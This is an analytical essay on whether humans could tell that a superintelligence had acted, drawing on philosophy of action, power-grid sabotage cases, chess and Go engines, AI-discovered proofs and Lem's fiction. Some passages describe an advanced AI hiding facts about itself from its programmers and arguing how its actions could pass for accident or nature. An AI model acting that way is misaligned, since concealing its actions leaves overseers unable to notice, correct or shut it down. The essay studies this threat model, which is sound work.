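# Whether humans could recognise that a superintelligence is acting, and the limits of analogies for intelligence gaps

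## What counts as an action and as recognising one

A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence often suppose that such a system would do things nobody could explain. Some also suppose that it could do things nobody would recognise as anyone's actions, because the results would look like accidents or natural events. The second claim is much stronger, and evidence that people would fail to understand a superintelligence's actions is not by itself evidence that they would fail to notice them. Distinguishing the two claims requires definitions of what an action is and what an observer must know to recognise one.

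The same difficulty comes up with power cuts, because residents who lose electricity can't tell from their homes whether the cause was sabotage or a fault. In June 2026, parts of Chennai, in southern India, and its suburbs lost electricity on a Saturday night, and residents in several areas protested after outages of two to four hours. The state's electricity minister, CTR Nirmal Kumar, blamed "deliberate sabotage" and said that people had pulled fuses to provoke protests. A senior official of the state electricity board attributed the disruptions to tripping (the automatic opening of a protective switch) and problems in the distribution network. *TN Electricity minister alleges 'deliberate sabotage' behind recurring Chennai power cuts* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported both accounts, along with the minister's statement that officials were checking the times and places of the failures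 for suspicious, repetitive patterns.

### Actions and their descriptions

Almost everything acts in a loose sense. In *Action*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of action, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum note that a fire acts on the log it burns, but that ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a narrower sense. The narrower sense is the useful one here. An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by goals and by beliefs about how to reach them. An action is something an agent does for a purpose, such as pulling a fuse to start a protest, as opposed to something that merely happens, such as lightning destroying a transformer.

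In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) distinguished three ways a person might spill coffee. They may spill it on purpose. They may empty the cup on purpose, believing it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is still their action, although they did not spill it intentionally. Or a companion may jiggle their hand, in which case the spill is not their action. The puddle could be the same in all three cases. Davidson's criterion is that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under some description. The person who mistook coffee for tea meets this criterion because they intentionally emptied the cup. When a companion jiggles the person's hand, there is no such description.

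Davidson was building on Elizabeth Anscombe, whose example in *Intention* (1957) is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm up and down, contracting certain muscles, pumping water, replenishing a house's supply and, because somebody contaminated the source, poisoning the people who live there. All of these describe one event. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intention* sets out, when the man is asked why he is moving his arm, and then why he is doing that, each answer gives a further description of the same action, such as that he is pumping water or filling the tank. Some descriptions never appear in his answers. He probably isn't thinking about his muscles, and whether he is intentionally poisoning anyone depends on what he knows and wants.

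So an observer can know that someone acted on purpose without knowing the description that mattered to the agent. Police in western Germany were in roughly this position in September 2026. A short circuit at the Bergheim substation near Cologne put several power lines out of service, and five coal-fired units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts went offline. ABC News reported in *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) that police said they were assuming a deliberate act and not a technical defect. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported in *Bergheim* that unknown people had put cables over the overhead line. Investigators could therefore describe the act as "laying cables across a power line", which it is hard to see how anyone could do by accident, but they did not have the answer to the next "Why?".

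Davidson also held that whether an event is an action does not depend on how anyone describes it. If somebody brought it about intentionally under one description, it is still an action even if every witness calls it a fault or a storm. Knowing one fact about an event, such as Davidson's example that it is a case of knocking over a policeman, may not tell anyone whether it is an action. The idea of an unrecognised action, whose effects people may see but attribute to chance, nature or malfunction, is therefore coherent. We need evidence, not just the concept of action, to judge how often such actions could occur.

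However, agents often give themselves away through effects they didn't intend. In another of Davidson's cases, a householder flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar that somebody is home. An agent that wanted to stay hidden would have to control the side effects of its actions as well as the effects it wanted.

### Treating a system as an agent

Anscombe's method relies on being able to ask the agent "Why?", or at least on there being an answer that the agent could give. Observers of a silent or deceptive system need another method, and Daniel Dennett (1981) described the most widely used one in *True Believers*. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. An observer taking the physical stance works from the thing's material and the laws of physics, as one would for an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. An observer taking the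 design stance assumes that the clock will do what clocks are for, and predicts that it will ring at the time it is set for. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

The intentional stance can narrow the possibilities without picking out one of them. In a typical chess position, a player has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering, and the stance directs attention to those. Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines an intentional system as any system whose performance can be predicted and explained this way, "whatever its innards", so both people and computer programs can qualify.

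Dennett himself raised the objection that even a piece of furniture seems predictable in this way. If we say that the lectern in a lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. He replied that ascribing these beliefs and desires adds no predictive power, since everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs to fit.

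Claims of sabotage deserve the same test. An official who waits for each outage and then imagines a saboteur who wanted that very outage is treating the grid like the lectern. An official who reasons from the supposed aim of provoking protests to the next street and the next evening, and turns out to be right more often than the maintenance records would have allowed, has found something. (Formal measures of agency put numbers on this kind of comparison.)

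The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection to Dennett by imagining Martians of vastly superior intellect who could predict all human behaviour from physics alone, down to the finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares. They could treat people as engineers treat thermostats, with no need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. Humans would then seem to be agents only to observers as limited as themselves. Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something objective. Countless different movements, by different people, could have placed the same order with the same result for the market, and one can see what those movements have in common only by treating the broker as someone who wants shares. Although observers choose whether to adopt this stance, whether it would work doesn't depend on them, so a system can be an agent even if nobody has thought of treating it as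 one.

Many philosophers want more than predictive success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that most defenders of the standard theory of action are realists, who think it is correct to ascribe beliefs and desires only to a system with the right internal states. Davidson thought that having such states required language. Others argue that simple organisms act without representing anything. The dispute matters in practice for artificial systems, because engineers can sometimes inspect the internals and a realist will want them to. It matters less to someone investigating a failed substation, who has only behaviour and traces as evidence.

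Dennett's method is to assume that an unknown agent wants the things on a familiar list, beginning with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. He conceded that stranger desires need a special explanation, so the list may be a poor starting point for a system whose goals nobody knows.

### Four ways to fail

Suppose the minister in Chennai was right and someone was going round pulling fuses. Residents could still be unaware of this in different ways.

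Observers might fail to predict an action even if they know nearly everything else about it. A household could know who was causing power cuts and why, but still not know which street would lose power next. This is normal when an agent is smarter than its observers. Writers on AI use the term "Vingean unpredictability" for the inability to predict such an agent's exact moves, even when its goal is known.

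An action is unexplained when people know that it is an action but cannot say what it is for or how it works. For example, a camera might record a man opening a junction box and taking something out, and nobody can say why. Or technicians might find that someone has rewired the box in a way none of them can follow.

Humans might see the effects of a superintelligence's action without recognising that anyone has acted. Suppose someone causes a power cut and a repair crew blames an overloaded circuit. The residents have seen the effect, and the crew may completely understand the electrical side of it, but none of them knows that somebody caused it. The comparison of humanity with a chimpanzee looking at a skyscraper, unaware that anyone built it, is about this failure of recognition.

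Or they might notice no effect at all. The intruder leaves the fuses alone and draws a current too small to show on any bill, so nobody sees anything to explain. An effect can also go unnoticed only for a time. In the passage of Anscombe's story reproduced in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, the poison accumulates in the body and has no noticeable effects until it is too late for a cure.

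The cases do not support ranking these on a single scale, with observers losing one after another as the agent becomes more intelligent. Nozick's Martians predict everything without recognising anybody. On a smaller scale, a resident who has learned that the power fails around nine most evenings, and who blames peak demand, can predict the outages without recognising that someone is causing them. Observers can also recognise an action before it has had much effect. On the day of the Bergheim short circuit, ABC News reported, authorities found several explosive devices at another German substation, near the Jänschwalde power plant. A few had caused short circuits, but there was no general outage. The devices were enough to identify the event as an attack, whatever larger effect the attackers had hoped for.

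### Whether, who and why

Once investigators suspect an agent, they can ask whether there is one, which one it is and what it wants. They may answer these questions years apart. On 23 December 2015, about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors lost power. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a team of American officials interviewed staff at six organisations and concluded that external attackers had caused the outages. The team could not examine the technical evidence independently, but the staff's accounts agreed. The attacks on the three companies had come within thirty minutes of each other. The attackers had operated the circuit breakers remotely and wiped systems afterwards. They had also scheduled servers' backup power supplies to disconnect, apparently to hinder repairs, which suggests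 an agent rather than an equipment fault.

That settled whether there was an agent. The alert did not name the attackers until an update in July 2021, in which the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in an online collection of cyber incidents, lists the attackers' purpose as unknown but includes a guess that they were testing a remote operation. An argument that people could never work out a superintelligence's goals concerns only what an agent wants, and leaves open whether people could tell that an agent was there.

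Besides a miss, which is failing to detect an agent that is there, observers can raise a false alarm by detecting one that is not. On 28 April 2025, most of Spain and Portugal lost power after about 15 gigawatts of generation dropped off the Spanish system within five seconds. People in the street and some local politicians speculated about a cyberattack, and Spain's High Court said it would investigate the possibility, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). By the next day, the grid operator reported that it had found no intrusion into its control systems. A government inquiry then traced the collapse to a failure to control voltage. In March 2026, an expert panel's final report, published by the European network of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), described many interacting technical factors, including oscillations and cascading generator disconnections. It was reasonable to investigate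 an attack, but anyone who concluded that there had been one raised a false alarm. Human decisions, including what the Spanish inquiry called bad planning, contributed to the blackout, but on these findings nobody intended it.

Reducing one kind of error, false alarms or misses, tends to increase the other. Suppose a city has 1,000 outages a year, ten of them deliberate. An inspector who catches nine of the ten but wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the genuine faults will raise about 50 false alarms, so about five in six accusations will be wrong. A stricter inspector who wrongly suspects one genuine fault in 200 will raise only about five false alarms, but might catch only four of the ten deliberate outages. The stricter inspector's record will also look better than it is, because false alarms tend to be discovered when someone checks them, while missed sabotage stays on record as a fault.

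Failing to recognise an act as an act matters especially for catastrophic risk, because people cannot respond to an agent they do not know is there. Not understanding an agent is a handicap, but people can still act against it. The German authorities could guard substations and look for suspects without knowing anybody's motive. A repair crew that believes a circuit is faulty, however, will replace the fuse and leave. That is the right response to a fault, but a person pulling fuses can move to another street or find a method that looks even more like wear.

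A capable artificial agent might also have reasons to encourage the mistake. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how a system that can model other minds could foresee that its programmers would obstruct its goals, and might then try to hide facts about itself from them. If it succeeded, its operators would be able to switch it off but would see no reason to.

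## Seeing an action without understanding it

Chess is the standard example of Vingean unpredictability, in which people know what a smarter agent wants but cannot predict its exact moves. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. Anyone who could predict, unaided, every move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. People who cannot play that well therefore cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out this argument under a passage by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, after whom the idea is named. Vinge's editor told him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" when Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than a human's.

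In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) extended the argument beyond chess. He argued that anyone who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. In chess, anyone who can predict a move can also play it, but this isn't true of every action. A patient can predict that a surgeon will remove an inflamed appendix without being able to remove one. So the proof rules out only predictions detailed enough to copy. It also doesn't rule out predicting some moves, such as an obvious recapture, or predicting with a computer's help. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the second exception explicit. Deep Blue's programmers gave up predicting its exact moves "without machine aid", but they could still run a second copy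 of it.

The outcome also stays predictable. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. The stronger they believed it was, the more confident they could be that it would win, and the less confident about its next move. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but you should expect a much easier game against RandomBlue.

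Suppose your opponent makes a move to which you gave one chance in a hundred. If the opponent is RandomBlue, the move was drawn at random and is probably bad, so you can expect to win sooner. If it is Deep Blue, the program rated this move above the ones you favoured. The move probably has a strength you missed, so your prospects are worse than you thought. A surprising move is a sign of skill only to someone who already believes a skilled player chose it. Someone who did not know which opponent they faced would learn little from one odd move and would have to see who kept winning.

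People disagree about how much else they could predict about a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected that such a system would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that anyone who knew its values could predict roughly how it would rearrange what it reached. The second prediction depends on how well people know the system's values, and they may not know them. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude.

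A surprising action doesn't imply superior intelligence either. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program less competent than a person overall may still find an option nobody foresaw, by searching among options that people find hard to explore.

### The air conditioner

A chess player who sees Deep Blue's move knows all the rules that make it a good move, and lacks only the calculation. People can also fail to understand an action because they don't know the relevant facts. Someone from the tenth century who was asked how people in the twentieth would cool their houses would understand the problem. They might suggest building somewhere cooler or diverting a stream through the house, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. Even if they saw its exact blueprint, they wouldn't expect it to cool anything, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends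 on its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

An agent is strongly cognitively uncontainable if it has strategies that observers would not expect to work even if shown them in advance. This depends on the domain. No agent can be strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, because people who know the basic strategy can already play perfectly and force a draw. Arbital, which gives this example, adds the caveat that a computer playing tic-tac-toe is also a physical object. If it could use its transistors as a radio, reach the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent, it would have options the rules don't cover.

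One argument for expecting superintelligence to be strongly uncontainable is that some domains are rich and poorly understood. Human psychology is the usual example, since people keep discovering surprising ways to influence one another. Another argument is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, although they were biologically the same as their twentieth-century descendants. It would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly liken humanity facing a superintelligence to the Aztecs facing Spanish soldiers with guns.

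But people know some domains very well. Chemists understand reactions well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of visible aliens is also weak evidence against some powers, such as faster-than-light travel.

The chemistry example is less reassuring than it seems, because it rules out only one method of reaching an outcome. An eighteenth-century chemist who concluded that lead could never become gold would have been wrong, even though no reagent in the laboratory could turn one into the other. Physicists can now make gold from other elements in particle accelerators. The historical argument also has a weakness, because it depends on as much useful physics remaining undiscovered now as in the tenth century, and nobody knows whether that is true. It seems reasonable to expect strong uncontainability in psychology,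 biology and large parts of engineering, and to be more doubtful where a superintelligence would need new fundamental laws.

These comparisons are weak evidence about permanent incomprehension. The person from the tenth century doesn't foresee that the machine will work, but once somebody switches it on, they can feel the cold air, and a patient teacher could explain pressure and temperature to them. Whether some truths would remain out of reach even with the best teacher is a separate question. The observers in these stories can also tell that an agent is involved. A person holding a blueprint knows that somebody drew it, and the Aztecs recognised the Spaniards as agents.

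### Explanations that nobody could follow

Yampolskiy has argued for a stronger conclusion. His paper *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines unexplainability to mean that certain decisions of an intelligent system cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. It defines incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand a completely accurate explanation of certain decisions.

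Yampolskiy's main example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts to assess a mortgage applicant. If the bank explains a refusal by naming the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed. If it instead provides all hundred along with the network's weights, the applicant has an accurate copy of the system but still doesn't understand the refusal. Yampolskiy supports the example with the theorem that no method can shorten every string without losing information, because there are more strings of a given length than there are shorter strings. He argues that since a decision and the model behind it can be written as a string, some decisions have no explanation shorter than the whole model.

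The theorem is correct, but it applies to an explanation only if the explanation has to preserve everything. A short statement can often be exactly true and still answer the question. "With a slightly higher income, you would have got the loan" may be one, and the bank can test it by running the network again. Similarly, in Yampolskiy's own chess example, a program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves, without listing the millions of positions it rejected. Strings that can't be compressed are typically the ones without any pattern, so decisions made for good reasons might be easier to compress than most, although this isn't guaranteed.

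Yampolskiy also appeals to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, rich enough for arithmetic, and could be listed by a computer, some true statements cannot be proved from it. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions would have no explanation. But a program reaches a decision through a finite series of steps, and a record of those steps proves that the program had to reach it. There might still be no proof that the decision was the best one. Yampolskiy concedes that his translation of decisions into statements need not preserve their meaning.

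Yampolskiy's argument from automata theory, the mathematical study of simple machines, bears most directly on the limits of minds. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, because it would have to remember how many are still open, and a long enough formula would exhaust its states. A machine that can also keep a stack of notes can do this, but it fails at harder tasks that a more powerful machine can manage. Yampolskiy infers that people will likewise fail to understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, because in practice people and the superintelligence do not belong to the same class of machine.

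Yampolskiy then adds that they do belong to it "theoretically, given infinite time", which removes the support that the theorems were supposed to give. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out every step of any computer program. A superintelligence would have a finite memory, so strictly speaking it would be a finite automaton too, though a vast one. The remaining difference is in resources. Yampolskiy compares the seven or so items that people can hold in short-term memory with the trillion that a machine might hold. That gap matters a great deal, because nobody can use an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read. But people get round small memories with notes, computers and colleagues, and by finding shorter explanations, so how much they could follow is an empirical question. The theorems also concern machines that give correct yes-or-no answers, which is closer to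 checking an explanation than to understanding it.

### Moves on a board

Board games provide the best-documented cases of machines doing things that experts could not explain. In March 2016 the South Korean champion Lee Sedol played a Go match against DeepMind's program AlphaGo. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call it an exceptionally strong, novel idea and a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. The move is a clear case of Vingean unpredictability but weaker evidence of incomprehensibility, because experts could see afterwards that it was strong.

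A better candidate comes from chess endgames. A computer can start from every possible checkmate with a given set of pieces and work backwards one move at a time, labelling each position as a win or not and recording how far away the win is. Anyone who looks up each move in the resulting table, called a tablebase, will play perfectly. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported such a computation for king, rook and knight against king and two knights. From one position, White needs 243 moves before it can safely capture a piece, if both sides play perfectly. Later calculations, partly by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, found that checkmate from the same position takes 262 moves.

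*Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (Friedel, 2015) describes how these moves look to a strong player. White seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, or hems in the black knights and then releases them for another thirty or forty moves. Yet eleven of White's first fourteen moves are the only ones that keep the win. Friedel once showed Kasparov and four of his analysts two positions from the endgame, twelve moves apart, and asked which came first. Kasparov burst out laughing because there was no way to tell.

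This case fits Yampolskiy's definition well. The tablebase contains a complete and accurate justification of every move, but people can do little with it except look things up. However, no superintelligence was involved. The computer enumerated about six billion positions, and this produced no idea that could have been passed on. Perhaps a greater mind would grasp a pattern in the list, or perhaps no shorter explanation exists, in which case Kasparov's team did not fail to understand anything.

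Stiller called the analysis of the longest wins "fairly impenetrable", but noted that humans can sometimes understand a mutual zugzwang, a position in which each side would prefer the other to move. His program found one in which a black rook is stuck in a corner and the two kings race towards it. Black loses if it moves first, because the white king gets there in time, but draws if White moves first.

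People can also learn a verdict without the reasons for it. Many experts believed that the chess endgame of king, rook and bishop against king and two knights was usually a draw. Stiller's program found that White wins from 96 per cent of the positions, though White may need 223 moves to do so. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian chess editor, had claimed in the early 1900s that the defence was hopeless, but later authorities dismissed his claim.

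### Teaching grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested whether experts could learn chess concepts from a machine that humans did not already have. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human concepts in its neural network, although the program had not been trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar ones. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines it had evaluated, and searched for a direction in the network's internal activity that separated the two. They treated each such direction as a possible concept.

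They then filtered the candidates for concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

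Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, took part. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with no hint of what the concepts were. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
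|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Of the thirteen concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the black king so much that White can later give up its queen, though the detour looks like a waste of time. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing the analysis.

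Schut, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their study, with four players and about a dozen puzzles each, is a proof of concept. The players may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general, and there was no comparison group to rule this out. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

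Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, so their results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They do show that the best players can learn from examples to find moves they could not have foreseen.

### Proofs found by AI

In 2026 AI systems settled some well-known mathematical questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, recounts that the model used methods from algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had developed for quite different purposes. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers in a companion paper published the same day.

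The clearest case came in October, when *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypotheses about how fast certain problems can be solved. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n², where n is the length of the list, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. Nor could anyone lower the exponent in n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network (APSP). Computer scientists came to assume that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard too. The paper lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent alone would save only about 1 per cent of the time, but the theoretical consequences are large because the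 known links between problems now give faster algorithms for many of them.

Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then worked to understand, simplify, strengthen and extend it. They could state its central idea briefly. An algorithm from 1982 multiplies certain large matrices (tables of numbers) using an identity published in 1981, and the new algorithm leaves out the operations that contribute only to entries nobody needs. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. So they could not have predicted the solution, but its ingredients had been in the literature for more than forty years. They were more like a chess player who missed a move than someone from the tenth century looking at a compressor.

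Nine days later, Karingula and Lovett (2026), in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, made the argument simpler still, at the price of a smaller improvement. They too had help from AI systems. The core of their version is an identity that a reader can check with school algebra. Suppose that we want p₁q₁ + p₂q₂, which takes two multiplications. Set p₃ = 0 and q₃ = −q₁ − q₂, choose any numbers x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and for each j from 1 to 3 compute

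(x₁ + pⱼ)(yⱼ + qⱼ) + (x₂ − pⱼ)yⱼ.

Add up the three results and subtract (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). Everything cancels except p₁q₁ + p₂q₂.

This replaces two multiplications with seven, which looks wasteful, as AlphaZero's bishop move did, until one sees that many entries of the matrix can share six of the seven products. Karingula and Lovett choose the x's and y's to make this sharing possible. If each shared product is used in k entries, an entry needs one multiplication of its own plus 6/k shared ones. With k = 81, that is about 1.07 multiplications instead of 2, and the reduction grows when the algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks.

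People can check a result without understanding it. Claude also verified the main results of the October paper in Lean, a language in which a computer confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Someone could trust that verification without knowing why the algorithm is fast, though they would still need to know that the formal statement means what they think it means. Park describes one attempt to formalise the Erdős disproof in which an automated system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a formalisation but assumed the two deepest results it relied on.

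Park distinguishes a proof, which is a product, from understanding, which is a capacity. One can test that capacity. People who understand an argument can shorten it, adapt it to a new problem or say which parts are essential, as Karingula and Lovett did. Grandmasters who understand an idea can use it in positions they have not seen, which is why Schut and colleagues gave them new puzzles at the end. By this standard, specialists understood the 3SUM algorithm within days, while people can check and use the 262-move endgame but still cannot understand it. A superintelligence might produce far more results like the endgame, or produce results of both kinds faster than anyone could study them.

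Either way, people would be puzzling over something they already knew was an agent's work. Lee Sedol knew who his opponent was, and Kasparov knew that both of Friedel's positions belonged to a winning line. Alman and Vassilevska Williams knew where their algorithm had come from. Nobody had to work out from the moves or the mathematics alone that something had acted, so these cases are not evidence that people would mistake a superintelligence's actions for accidents or natural events. No collection of such cases could provide that evidence, because an action becomes a famous puzzle only after somebody has recognised it as an action.

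## How an action could pass for accident or nature

With no confirmed examples to study, the case that a superintelligence's actions could pass for accident or nature must rest on argument and thought experiments. One of the most useful, from science fiction, involves two superintelligences. The observers notice one at work, but the narrator thinks they would never have noticed the other.

### Honest Annie

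The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, described two superintelligent computers that the American military handed over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Golem XIV gives lectures and talks to its staff. Honest Annie is more powerful and has no interest in people. In an afterword, a fictional member of the staff tells how a secret group called the Hussites (from "Humanity Salvation Squad") tried to destroy both machines. They planned to drive a remote-controlled truck full of dynamite into the underground car park. Only a few guards and a steel shutter protected it, but five attempts in a row failed.

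Once, the truck's brakes jammed on the way, and repairing them took until dawn. Another time, the radio transmitter meant to steer the truck and set off the dynamite broke down. Then the two people directing the operation came down with meningitis and called for help instead of giving the signal. The next day, a gas tank exploded and caught a back-up team in the fire. Finally, after the group had replaced its key people and duplicated its arrangements, the dynamite blew up as they were loading it, killing four of them.

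One of the leaders, a young physicist, decided from the order of the mishaps that they were not ordinary accidents. They had affected machinery first and then people, causing illness, then burns, then deaths. They had also occurred farther and farther from the Institute. Any one of them could have had an ordinary explanation, such as jammed brakes or dynamite going off while someone handled it in a garage.

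That evidence is weaker than it looks, since the distances might have grown only because later attempts failed at earlier stages. The first truck was already on its way to the Institute, while the last was still at a repair shop seventy miles away. The more often such plots fail without interference, the less strongly the whole series points to an agent.

The narrator believes that the physicist was right and that the agent was Honest Annie. Annie treated the plotters as a person treats flies, first waving them away and then swatting them, and did not care whether they worked out what was happening. The narrator thinks Golem would have stopped them so subtly that they would have seen only bad luck, even when they looked at all five failures together, but admits having no proof of this. Annie is the more intelligent machine in the story, yet Annie's actions are the ones people detect, so whether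 observers notice an agent depends partly on whether it minds being noticed.

The physicist later raised a false alarm. The Hussites built an atomic bomb, and while a driver was taking it to Nevada, the radio reported Golem's "death". The driver stopped to telephone for instructions. The physicist, who already believed they faced a hidden opponent, concluded that Golem had faked its death to provoke that call, and for months the group treated the machine's silence as a tactic. According to the narrator, Golem had left for reasons unrelated to the plot.

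### The argument in three premises

The argument that a superintelligence could act without people recognising it runs as follows.

1. People recognise an action from its effects by comparing what happened with their background model, which is their account of what would happen if no agent were at work.
2. An agent far more capable than its observers can get what it wants through causes that their background model leaves out or treats as ordinary.
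3. When people see an effect and know of no agent that could have produced it, they put it down to chance, a fault or nature.

If all three are true, people could see the effects of a superintelligence's actions without realising that anyone had acted.

An experiment supports the first premise. In *Sounds of Hidden Agents*, Kim and Schachner (2025) showed 60 adults and 60 children an animated hill with xylophone bars set into it. A curtain then covered the scene, five descending notes played, and participants had to say whether a ball had rolled down the hill or a cartoon character called Fred had been there. A rolling ball would have produced evenly timed notes if the bars were evenly spaced, and uneven notes if they were not. Adults tended to choose Fred when the timing didn't match the spacing, which suggests they were judging whether a ball could have made the sounds. Six-year-olds reasoned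 the same way, but four- and five-year-olds went by the sounds alone.

People often recognise agents without any such comparison, because they see them or because somebody talks. Lem's plot came to light when a member of the group wrote to *Time* magazine. The premise therefore covers only recognition from effects. This includes finding a device, as the German police did near Jänschwalde, since explosives at a substation are evidence of an agent only because nothing else leaves them there. The engineers who run an artificial system might learn what it is doing from records of its workings, even if bystanders could never infer it from what happens to them.

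The second premise needs care, because an unknown cause usually has an unexpected effect. An air conditioner, for example, would surprise someone from the tenth century. If a superintelligence used undiscovered physics, the results might be very conspicuous. To pass for accident or nature, an action needs an effect that looks like something that happens anyway. Whether the cause is familiar matters much less. The plotters saw a jammed brake, though Honest Annie's methods were presumably far beyond human engineering.

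Critics can reply that the premise asks too much of any agent, which would have to know what looks ordinary to many different observers and also control its side effects. The defence is that people's background models of what is ordinary are loose. A mechanic who finds a worn brake replaces it and seldom asks what wore it down. People know roughly how many garages burn down in a year but not which ones will, so an agent could choose the garages without upsetting anyone's expectations. Repetition limits this freedom. Nobody would learn anything from one jammed brake, but Annie needed five mishaps, which were enough to form a pattern. The premise is most plausible for an agent that can get large results from a few well-placed events. Greater intelligence should help with that, but nobody knows how much.

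The third premise seems to conflict with a human tendency to see agents everywhere. Children who understand that batteries and wires can make objects move still tend to prefer explanations that involve agents. *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* suggests that one reason may be that an unknown intention is easier to imagine than an unknown mechanism. Harm seems to strengthen the tendency. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* describes experiments in which six-month-olds who had watched a mechanical claw block someone's goal later treated the claw as an agent. Infants who had seen it help, or open or close a box with the same movements, did not. Adults likewise tend to blame malevolent agents for very bad outcomes.

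But adults regularly attribute neutral, everyday events to physical forces or chance. The third premise therefore looks strongest for actions with dull or welcome effects, and weakest for disasters. Even after a disaster, investigators can reject people's first suspicions. Those who investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal were apparently right to reject the early talk of a cyberattack. But if an agent had caused the blackout and left only the traces of a technical failure, the same careful investigators would have cleared it.

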